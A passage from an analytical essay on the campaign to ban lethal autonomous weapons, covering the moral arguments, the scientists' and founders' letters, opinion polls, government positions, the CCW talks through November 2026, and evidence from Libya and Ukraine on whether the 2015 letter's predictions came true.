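The Campaign modelled itself on the movements against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, as Goose explained in an article on the Human Rights Watch website. He wanted a complete ban, and opposed rules that would allow autonomous weapons only in certain places or for certain purposes, because he expected countries to break such rules in the heat of battle. A campaign for a complete ban needs arguments that apply however accurate the weapons become, and the Campaign relied on arguments about dignity, accountability and public conscience.

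The argument from dignity is that a machine that kills a person treats that person as an object. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, quote the political scientist Frank Sauer's statement that "a machine taking a human life has no conception of what its action means". A victim can at least plead with a soldier, who can decide not to shoot. Critics answer that the victim may not care who or what fired, and that soldiers often show no mercy. A stronger objection is that an artillery crew never sees the people it kills ten kilometres away, and those people cannot plead either. If dignity requires the killer to consider each victim as a person, much of lawful modern warfare also violates it. Campaigners can reply that the crew at least knows which place it is shelling, but that is a difference of degree.

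The accountability gap is the possibility that an autonomous weapon kills people unlawfully and nobody can fairly be blamed. The operator did not choose the target, the programmer could not foresee the situation, and a court cannot punish a machine. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic made this case in *Mind the Gap*, a report they presented to the April 2015 CCW meeting, according to Common Dreams (2015).

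Russell noted that proponents see no new gap in accountability, because the people who launch an attack are guilty of either criminal intent or criminal negligence. This argument is convincing if a commander sends a weapon into a crowded market knowing that it makes mistakes, but less so if a weapon passes every test and then attacks a crowd for a reason nobody foresaw. War crimes usually require intent, so a court might convict no one. But the same can happen when an ordinary guided missile malfunctions, and the state still has to answer for the damage. The gap is therefore real but narrower than campaigners suggest.

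Ryan Gariepy co-founded Clearpath, a Canadian robot maker that in 2014 became the first company to support a ban. He told IEEE Spectrum, for its article *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that he wanted fail-safes that outsiders could audit, so that investigators could trace the person who authorised an attack. He thought it was still unclear whether that person would be authorising one shot or attacks on a target for a set time.

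Campaigners based their argument from public conscience on the Martens Clause. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons violate both of the clause's standards, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and that states should therefore ban them. As evidence of public conscience, Goose said that most audiences he spoke to had a "visceral negative reaction" to the idea of such weapons.

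The Martens Clause may not be strong enough to prohibit a weapon by itself. In 1996 the International Court of Justice confirmed that the clause applied to nuclear weapons, but could not conclude that their use would be unlawful in every case. Campaigners can still use the clause to argue that governments should write a treaty, but they need to show what the public conscience demands, partly through opinion polls.

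### From the scientists' statement to *Slaughterbots*

The Campaign gained its first large group of scientists through ICRAC, one of its founding members. On 16 October 2013 ICRAC released a statement with 272 signatures calling for a ban (*Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots*, 2013). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) referred journalists to the statement when it advertised an event at the UN in New York five days later. Geoffrey Hinton and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman signed both the statement and the 2015 letter.

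ICRAC's *The Scientists' Call* mostly follows the Campaign's case. The signatories worried that robots would obscure human responsibility. They saw no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately or judge proportionality, then or in the foreseeable future. They added one security argument, that rival algorithms might interact unpredictably and start or escalate a conflict. In 2015 Russell and Tegmark made security the main argument and left out most of the rest.

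Hinton could consistently sign both documents, because an army can deploy a weapon that is unable to comply with the law. But the 2015 signatories expected armies to be able to deploy autonomous weapons within years, so anyone who remembered only the headlines might have thought the experts had changed their minds about the technology.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the 2015 letter as "swelling the ranks" of its movement. It opened its notice by describing a call to ban weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and quoted the word "offensive" only near the end. Writing in Scientific American a week after the launch, Asaro combined the researchers' warnings about arms races with the Campaign's arguments about accountability and the value of human life.

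By then the two groups were sharing speakers and money. Russell and Roff had addressed the CCW in April, at the meeting that received *Mind the Gap*. FLI had approved its grant to Roff and Article 36, a member of the Campaign's steering committee. FLI later paid for *Slaughterbots*, which Russell presented at an event the Campaign hosted, and released a sequel in 2021. Russell noticed that pictures from the first film gradually replaced the Terminator in news stories about autonomous weapons, something the Campaign had wanted since its launch.

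### The founders' letter and the pledge

Walsh organised a second letter and released it in Melbourne in August 2017, at the same AI conference series where the first had been released. This time the signatories were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, among them Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a reprint of the press release from Walsh's university, called the letter the first joint position by companies in the field. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted to show that industry shared the researchers' concern and to speed up the UN talks. A new group of government experts had been due to meet for the first time on the day of the letter's release, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because several states had not paid their contributions.

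The founders asked for less than a ban, although the press release and most headlines presented their letter as a call for one. They urged the CCW's members to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but did not use the words "ban", "offensive" or "meaningful human control". Walsh and Gariepy both said that they personally favoured a ban. The vaguer wording may have made it easier for other founders to sign, but it also makes their signatures weaker evidence of support for a treaty than those of 2015.

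In July 2018 FLI launched a pledge at the AI conference in Stockholm. The signatories promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using autonomous weapons, and not to support such work by others. Gizmodo reported about 160 companies, including DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals at the launch. Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* later gave totals of 244 organisations and 3,187 people.

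The pledge's signatories also adopted much of the Campaign's moral case. They agreed that people should never let a machine decide to take a human life, and they objected to killings for which nobody would be culpable.

| Document | Who signed | What they asked for or promised | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 statement | Computing and robotics experts | A ban on development and deployment | Responsibility and the laws of war |
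| 2015 letter | AI and robotics researchers, with other endorsers | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | A global arms race |
| 2017 letter | Company founders | Protection by the CCW's members, by unspecified means | An arms race, terror and misuse |
| 2018 pledge | Organisations and individuals | Laws against the weapons, and a promise to take no part in them | Morality and security |

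The pledge was the only one of the four that cost its signatories anything, because they gave up possible contracts. But nobody was responsible for checking that they kept their word, and companies that wanted to build autonomous weapons could decline to sign.

### Polls on autonomous weapons

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, ran a survey to test whether the public was as repelled by fully autonomous weapons as *Losing Humanity* had claimed. She reported the results in Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013). The market research company Ipsos later asked people in many countries about using such weapons in war, as described in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* and Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong*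 (2021). The table also includes responses from participants in an American experiment by Horowitz who received no extra information about the weapons.

| Survey | Sample | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| Horowitz, published 2016 | American volunteers, not a representative sample | 48% | 38% | 15% |
| Ipsos, December 2018 | 18,795 people in 26 countries | 61% | 22% | 17% |
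| Ipsos, December 2020 | Nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries | 62% | 21% | 17% |

More people opposed the weapons than supported them in all four surveys. In Carpenter's, 53% also backed the Campaign, but *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reports a margin of error of 3.6 points, so this was not clearly a majority. The Campaign commissioned the 2020 poll, and in ten of the countries the sample was richer and better connected than the population. Opinion also varied between countries. In 2018, half of Indian respondents supported the weapons, while Israelis were evenly split, with 41% in favor and 41% opposed.

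In 2020, Ipsos asked opponents what concerned them most. Two-thirds said that the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might fail technically. Carpenter had asked people to explain their answers in their own words, and Good Authority reports that supporters mostly talked about protecting "our troops". Few made Arkin's argument that robots might spare foreign civilians.

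### What changes people's minds

Horowitz told some of his participants that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and support rose. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only the weapons' possible advantages and had not asked what people would think if the robots malfunctioned or killed civilians. She also argued that conscience holds people back when self-interest pulls the other way, so an appeal to self-interest cannot measure it. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He said he had tested favourable arguments because Carpenter had already shown that people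 were opposed without them, and he agreed that unfavourable ones would probably increase opposition.

Carpenter was right that such an experiment cannot show where opinion would settle after a balanced debate. But a government that wanted autonomous weapons would not hold one. It would say that they save soldiers' lives, and Horowitz showed that this argument persuades some people.

It would probably also say that the enemy has them. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, in The Colgate Maroon-News, reports that Horowitz told students people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries are developing the weapons. A Brookings poll of 2,000 American internet users in August 2018 suggests a smaller effect. Support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were already doing so, though the question was not limited to autonomous weapons. If an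 arms race does weaken public opposition, the Campaign can rely on the public conscience only until the arms race that the researchers fear begins.

Accuracy seems to matter even more. In June 2022 Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka presented 999 Americans with a fictional UN operation against Boko Haram, an Islamist group in Nigeria. A commander had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a strike on a suspected training camp in a village. Without further information, only 7% of participants preferred the autonomous drone. The share was somewhat higher when they read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. When the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake, the published odds ratios imply that roughly 60% chose the autonomous one. A larger difference in risk raised that share only a little.

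The same researchers tested the Campaign's other arguments. Telling participants that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. On dignity, 71% saw no difference between the two drones. People seem to have a moral objection to killing by machine, as the Ipsos polls also suggest, but many will set it aside to save civilians.

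In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy, a terrorist group or an aggressive state, made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive.

*Beyond Killer Robots* reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries that compared support for six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. But people who opposed it on principle did not generally reject the other uses, such as software that identifies targets for air strikes. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were, if anything, slightly more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they thought their country would need it. This finding is awkward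 for the researchers behind the open letter, who hoped that fear of the technology would lead people to support a ban.

### What the alliance added and where aims diverged

The researchers' signatures helped most by showing that autonomous weapons were a real prospect. Asaro considered the letter significant because so many of the people who knew the most about AI and robotics had signed it. But their expertise covered only part of the argument, since a specialist in computer vision can judge what a drone will recognise but has no special authority on human dignity or on how governments behave in a crisis.

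The researchers also gave the Campaign an argument to use with governments that moral appeals would not persuade. Goose began his list of reasons for a ban with arms races and the spread of weapons to dictators and armed groups, and credited the AI community with drawing attention to these dangers. He also reassured AI researchers that the ban he wanted would cover only research on technology that was explicitly intended for autonomous weapons or had no other use.

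Moral arguments had wider appeal than Russell had expected when he chose to argue from self-interest. In 2016 Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to hand machines the decision to kill, and promised that his company would never allow it.

The clearest difference between the two demands concerned defensive weapons. At its launch, the Campaign had asked for a "comprehensive" ban, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). The letter's ban covered only offensive weapons. In practice, the two sides agreed about guns like Phalanx. The Campaign later stressed that its ban would not cover systems that fire automatically at incoming warheads, according to Scientific American. The two sides had less reason to agree about a sentry gun that shoots people at a border.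 The letter might permit such a gun because it may count as defensive, but the gun does exactly what the Campaign considered immoral.

Some signatories wanted the exemption to be wide. Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist in Sydney who had signed in 2015, told IEEE Spectrum two years later that a ban might stop Australia from developing "defensive killer robots" and leave it vulnerable to countries that ignored the ban. Someone who opposes the weapons on security grounds would have to take this risk seriously, but someone who thinks that no machine should decide to kill would not see it as a reason to allow them.

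The ban on small antipersonnel weapons that Tegmark's guests discussed in 2019 would have divided the two sides similarly, because it addressed the danger of cheap mass killing but not the principle that machines should not decide whom to kill.

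## How governments and militaries responded

When the letter came out, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for two years, and the major military powers had already taken positions on a ban. In its review of the year, *2015* (2015), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots coalition counted about 65 states that had expressed a view, but only two, the United States and Britain, that had issued a policy.

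### American policy and the third offset

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012, regulates autonomous weapons without banning any. Under the original version, developers could build three kinds of weapon through normal procedures:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised defensive weapons that do not select people as targets, such as Phalanx
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal force against equipment, such as jamming

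Anything else needed the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. These officials had to check that commanders and operators could exercise appropriate judgement, that the weapon worked in realistic tests, and that it was legal. The deputy secretary could waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal part.

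The directive therefore permitted the letter's own example, a quadcopter that hunts people, if three officials agreed. Campaigners sometimes missed this. The coalition's review of 2015 said the directive allowed only non-lethal autonomous weapons, which is true of the third category but not of the whole policy. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), Human Rights Watch's survey of 97 countries' positions, described the policy correctly and quoted the US statement that it "neither encourages nor prohibits" lethal autonomous weapons.

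American diplomats defended this freedom at the CCW in November 2015. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*, they called meaningful human control "too narrow" and equivalent to a ban, and preferred to speak of human judgement. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, later explained this preference in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), using the example of a fighter pilot whose computer warns that an enemy is about to fire. The pilot cannot see the enemy or check the sensor data, so he will almost always shoot. Ford concluded that the judgement people exercise while designing and deploying a weapon may matter more than their control at the moment of firing.

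The example shows that the person who pulls the trigger may have little control. But the pilot can still hold fire if he has information the software lacks, such as that a friendly aircraft is in the area, while the designers can allow only for situations they anticipated. Ford also doubted that anyone could define autonomous weapons well enough to ban them, but the CCW's provisional definition of 2025 has weakened that objection.

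Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, was meanwhile making autonomy central to military planning through a programme he called the third offset strategy. The United States had twice used technology to offset an enemy's larger forces, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. In speeches in November and December 2015, Work proposed to do it again with machines that learn from large amounts of data, software that helps commanders decide, equipment that assists individual soldiers, and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. He also wanted networked weapons that would keep working under jamming and cyberattack. The ban proposed in the letter would have permitted most of this, because a person would still choose the targets.

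In March 2016 Work told a Washington Post forum that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for functions too fast for people, such as cyber defence. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. American restraint therefore depended on the restraint of others, which is how the signatories expected an arms race to start.

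General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sounded firmer. In January 2016 he spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the question of what happens when a machine that can kill makes its own decisions. In 2017 he told senators that he did not think it reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life", as Russell recalled in Issues in Science and Technology. But he also said that the military still had to study such weapons, partly to find weaknesses in those an enemy might build. He was giving a personal judgement, and the directive continued to allow what he opposed.

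Roger Carr of BAE Systems surprised people by making a similar promise in a debate at the 2016 World Economic Forum. It bound only his company, and its practical meaning depends on which weapons BAE considers autonomous. Other military figures thought that armies would want these weapons whatever anyone promised. Sir Richard Barrons, a retired British general, asked why a commander would send a 19-year-old with a rifle into a house first if he could send a machine. In IBTimes UK's *Autonomous weapon systems are "bound to come", warns former UK defence chief*, he cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as a reason to doubt that rules would work.

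### Britain's reasons

In May 2016, Tobias Ellwood, a Foreign Office minister, set out Britain's case against a treaty in a letter to campaigners. Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016) reproduces the letter in full. Ellwood repeated that Britain would never seek to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human control. He opposed a ban because he thought international humanitarian law was already sufficient, and that a new treaty might undermine it by suggesting otherwise. He also expected more autonomy to make weapons more precise and so spare civilians. Finally, governments could not agree on what a ban would cover, including whether it would apply to highly automated weapons already in service.

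Ellwood rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" because deciding what is meaningful is "an almost entirely subjective judgment". The law he considered sufficient relies on an equally subjective test, whether civilian harm is "excessive". Britain soon softened its view. In a January 2017 letter, printed in Article 36's *UK government*, the Foreign Office official Paul Larkin called working definitions of autonomous weapons and "human control" an essential first step for the coming talks.

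Larkin added that fully autonomous weapons, as Britain defined them, could not satisfy the rules on distinction and proportionality, so they were probably already illegal. He still opposed a ban because he thought it could stifle research on logistics, surveillance and communications. But a treaty on weapons need not restrict logistics software, and if the weapons are already illegal, a ban would not stop Britain from using anything it could lawfully use now.

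Russell found Britain's position baffling. He told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that if such weapons could decide a war, Britain's policy was "one of military suicide", because it renounced them for itself while insisting that its enemies remain free to build them. The only explanation he could find was Britain's unusually strict definition of autonomous weapons.

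### Russia, Israel and China

Russia wanted to move more slowly than anyone else. In November 2015 its delegation said it was premature to hold formal talks about "virtual technology that does not have any operating models". According to Human Rights Watch, Russia also argued that existing law fully covers highly autonomous weapons. Together, these arguments imply that a treaty would never be due, since it would be premature before the weapons exist and unnecessary once they do. In 2015 Russia praised the April meeting for reaffirming the importance of meaningful human control, but by November 2019 it was calling the concept subjective and irrelevant.

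Like Arkin, Israel argued that autonomous weapons might comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do, so it asked other states to keep "an open mind". In November 2015 it called meaningful human control too "vague", declined to support a ban, and recommended an "incremental, step-by-step approach". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, compared this to the way nuclear-armed states talk about nuclear disarmament.

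China's position is the least clear. At the same meeting, it worried that applying humanitarian law to every weapon might lend legitimacy to some that should not exist. Reaching Critical Will counted it among the states calling for a ban. Human Rights Watch dates China's call to April 2018 and reports that China later limited it to the use of autonomous weapons, excluding their development and production. A ban only on use would let every army build the weapons and keep them ready for war. It might protect people in minor conflicts, but it would do little to prevent an arms race.

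### The states calling for a ban

The states that wanted a ban before July 2015 mostly gave moral and legal reasons. Pakistan, the first to call for one, said the weapons were illegal, unethical, unaccountable and destabilising. Cuba feared "a large and perpetual battlefield". The Holy See thought the weapons would make war more inhumane, and Bolivia said that nobody should delegate the right to life to a machine. Ghana made the more political point that the weapons' supporters "believe they will not be the victims, but that others will".

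The dates that Human Rights Watch gives for each state's first call produce the following count.

| Date | States calling for a ban for the first time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 to April 2015 | Pakistan, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Bolivia, Ghana | 7 |
| November 2015 | State of Palestine, Zimbabwe | 9 |
| April 2016 | Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, Nicaragua | 14 |
| December 2016 | Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru, Venezuela | 19 |
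| 2017 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda | 22 |
| 2018 | Austria, China (use only), Colombia, Djibouti, El Salvador, Morocco | 28 |
| 2019 | Jordan, Namibia | 30 |

Of the thirty countries, only China is among those that Human Rights Watch names as investing in autonomous weapons. The others had little to give up, so their support put moral pressure on the major powers but removed few weapons from any future arms race.

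### From informal meetings to a formal group

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had proposed a timetable for a treaty before the letter appeared. In *Recognizing the need for human control* (2015), published during the April meeting, it asked the CCW to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, with three or four weeks of talks in 2016. The review conference at the end of that year would then authorise negotiations, and a treaty would follow within two years.

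The CCW's members met on 12 and 13 November 2015, their first chance to act after the letter. At least eleven states, including China, Austria, Mexico and the Netherlands, wanted more formal talks. Russia considered them premature, and the members agreed to hold another informal week in April 2016 under the same German chair. The only new element was that participants "may agree by consensus on recommendations" for the review conference. The Campaign saw this as an improvement but complained that the CCW was, as usual, choosing to "go slow and aim low".

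At the meeting on 11–15 April 2016, Turkey and Mexico both said that the weapons did not exist. Turkey said it therefore hesitated to support a general prohibition, while Mexico gave this as the reason for a preventive ban. Mexico added that the negotiations need not take place in the CCW. The participants recommended that the review conference consider creating a formal group.

In December 2016 the review conference set up the group. According to The Engineer's *Experts call for international ban on autonomous weapons*, the 123 member states agreed unanimously. Russia could have blocked the decision by objecting, so it must have chosen not to. The group was due to meet in August 2017 but, after the funding shortfall, first met that November.

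The Campaign had won the formal process it wanted, but the formal group adopts its reports by consensus, so every participating state gained a veto over them. The informal meetings had ended with a summary that the chair wrote in a personal capacity, so no government could veto it.

### What the letter changed

Twelve states joined the call for a ban in the 17 months after the letter, bringing the total to nineteen. Seven had done so in the 26 months before it. The faster rate may reflect the timing of major meetings, where states tend to announce such positions, since two took place in 2016. Four states first called for a ban at the May 2014 meeting, and five did so at each of the two meetings in 2016. Nine of the twelve new supporters were from Latin America, a region whose countries had raised concerns as a group in May 2013.

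The reasons these states gave also came from the Campaign more than from the AI researchers. Chile, Costa Rica and Panama cited the ban on blinding lasers. The letter mentions that ban too, but Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan had begun citing it in 2013 and 2014. Iraq warned in November 2015 of "an arms race which could have catastrophic results", which is close to the letter's argument. But Sri Lanka had warned the CCW about the pace of war and regional stability in April, three months before the letter. None of the calls for a ban that Human Rights Watch quotes is limited to "offensive" weapons.

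The letter also cannot be credited with keeping the talks going. Goose (2015) said in *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event* on 17 April 2015, before the letter was published, that a consensus "clearly" existed to continue them the next year. Reaching Critical Will's account of the November meeting summarises the speeches of dozens of delegations and does not mention the letter.

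The clearest reply to AI researchers in an official record is from Michael Fallon, then defence secretary. Russell quoted it to the Lords in 2023 but did not specify whether Fallon was answering the open letter or the private one that Russell and other scientists had sent to David Cameron. Both sentences he quoted appear almost word for word in the Foreign Office's letters to Article 36, one in Ellwood's letter and the other in Larkin's.

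The letter did bring attention and access. The Campaign counted more than 1,800 news articles about it, and Walsh joined the coalition's work at the UN in New York that October. Russell led a delegation of scientists to the White House. Such meetings could have mattered. Kane recalled in Issues in Science and Technology that few diplomats at the early CCW meetings knew the subject and that they needed technical briefings. The UN did not always use the experts well. A speaker from DeepMind was disillusioned to get only a 30-minute slot, which he thought did not justify the trip to Geneva.

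Russell told the Lords that most AI researchers were surprised by how slowly armies had introduced autonomous weapons. He attributed this partly to caution among American officials, who had worried about breaking the rule of distinction since Heyns's 2013 report. If he is right, the legal argument that Russell considered a strategic mistake may have restrained armed forces more than the arms-race argument he replaced it with. The letter probably helped to make the subject respectable and urgent, but no state is known to have changed its position because of it.

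### Principles, failure and votes, 2017 to 2025

The new group began by producing a list of principles in 2018, which its members expanded to eleven in 2019. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions about using them, and the interaction between humans and machines should keep their use lawful. In *Statement on the Way Forward, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Wareham (2018) thanked the chair for a substantive outcome. But the principles are not legally binding. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), Algeria called them "not an end in themselves" and wanted a treaty to give them a legal foundation.

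In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating such a treaty. A year later the United States and Russia again called negotiations premature, and the American delegation warned against stigmatising weapons that "can have military and humanitarian benefits". The members gave themselves until the review conference of December 2021 to develop a "normative and operational framework", which could mean either a treaty or a set of guidelines.

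Countries at that conference could not agree on how to proceed. The United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct, while more than 30 countries wanted a ban. Afterwards, 23 states warned that the CCW had to produce a substantive result to remain a viable forum. The CCW's members scheduled ten days of talks for 2022.

The United States revised its own rules, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The new version kept the system of senior review and still banned no weapon. It moved the military's part of the approval to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, created a working group to advise the reviewers, and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. It also exempted from senior review some supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The next month the United States published a political declaration on military AI and invited other countries to endorse it. Russell told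 the Lords that nearly all the declaration's requirements, such as due care and attention to quality, applied equally well to "the manufacture and sale of sandwiches".

Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution and no state has a veto. In December 2023, 152 states voted for a resolution asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, and four, including Russia and India, voted against it. A second resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to three and led to consultations in New York in May 2025. The United States supported both but joined Russia in voting against a third in late 2025. Opponents of new rules can be isolated when each state has one vote, but the resolutions create no legal obligations, and many governments that voted for more discussion had not endorsed a ban.

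### The review conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November was the last real opportunity to reach one. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules. Russia held up the first day by disputing observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates continued informally to get around its veto. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes an American proposal for five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

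Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany proposed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. According to Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, a clear majority had backed a binding protocol earlier in the week but later gave way.

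| Time | What the members would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
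| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, confirmed in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The members announced their decision at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

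The consensus rule explains why the concessions all went one way. If the conference had failed, every state would have kept its existing freedom to build autonomous weapons. That outcome was acceptable to Russia, so it had little reason to compromise. Under majority voting, it would have needed to persuade other countries instead of simply waiting. Failure would have left the supporters of a treaty with nothing, and a Brazilian diplomat admitted that they had softened their positions for fear of this.

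The experts are to report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and either Russia or the United States could also block making it so. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was either half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Tegmark, who had helped write the letter eleven years earlier, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". Løvold concluded, as Wan and colleagues had, that governments serious about binding rules would have to write them outside the CCW.

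## How the letter's predictions have fared

Russell and Tegmark made five predictions in the Future of Life Institute's letter, but they gave a time only for the first. Nobody can refute a prediction that has no deadline, so each one needs a test that the evidence could fail:

1. Armies would be able to deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades". The test is whether, by July 2025, an armed force had used a weapon that searched for people or vehicles and attacked them by itself.
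2. If a major power pushed ahead, a global arms race would follow. The test is whether at least two rivals responded to such a push with large programmes of their own.
3. The weapons would become cheap and common. The test is whether several military powers make them by the tens of thousands each year, for no more than a few thousand dollars apiece.
4. They would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The test is whether an armed group, or a ruler attacking his own people, has used one.
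5. AI might suffer a major public backlash. The test is whether people turned against AI largely because of weapons, and whether governments then restricted its civilian uses.

The first test is stricter than the letter's wording, because an army may be able to deploy a weapon and decide not to. But outsiders can seldom check what an army could deploy. The test also leaves out weapons that hunt radars, because the Harpy was doing that long before 2015 and so it didn't need predicting. Drones with human pilots don't count towards any of the first four tests, however cheap or deadly, because the letter excluded them.

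### Libya, 2020

For five years the usual example of an autonomous weapon in combat was the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate that carries about three pounds of explosive. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) mentioned it while investigating breaches of an arms embargo. In 2020, Turkish-backed forces allied to the government in Tripoli drove back the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

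The panel did not establish that a robot had decided to kill someone, although newspapers around the world took this to be the first time one had. Its use of the word "or" means that piloted aircraft may have carried out any given attack. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 also has a manual mode, and the panel gave no evidence in that passage of which mode the operators had used. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both pointed out that the panel also did not specify whether the drones had killed anyone. The manufacturer's chief executive later told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the drone could not attack a target until an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious reason to deny that the drone attacked autonomously, though his company had also had a reason to exaggerate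 its autonomy when advertising it.

Even the date of the attack is uncertain. Many accounts place it in March 2020, when the offensive began, but the panel, in its list of embargo violations, dates its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May. The panel also listed an Israeli-made Harpy, identified on 6 April. The Harpy received very little attention, although there is far less doubt that it selects its own targets.

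The panel used the word "remotely", but Russell went further and wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the Kargus had "autonomously" hunted down retreating fighters. The Libyan case is good evidence that a drone designed to find and attack people had reached a war within five years of the letter, but it does little to show that the drone found and attacked anyone without human help.

### Ukraine and Russia

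Most of the AI in the drones that Ukraine and Russia use only steers the last few hundred metres, after a pilot flying by video has picked a target and locked on to it. This helps because pilots often lose the signal close to the target. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes this as the only use of machine vision at scale until recently. The letter's ban would not apply to it, because a human has chosen the target.

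On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones that its agents had hidden in lorries and launched near the airfields. Ukraine's security service said that software took over when a drone lost its signal. But President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had as many pilots as drones, so it was not the kind of attack Stuart Russell feared, in which a few people could launch large numbers of weapons.

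The evidence that Ukraine has gone further comes mainly from one man, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. The magazine published the story on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Ten quadcopters flew to the Russian lines with no link to an operator, under instructions to attack whatever they found in a given area. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* The drones sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones flew over afterwards to look for the results, which Kokhanovskyy gave as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

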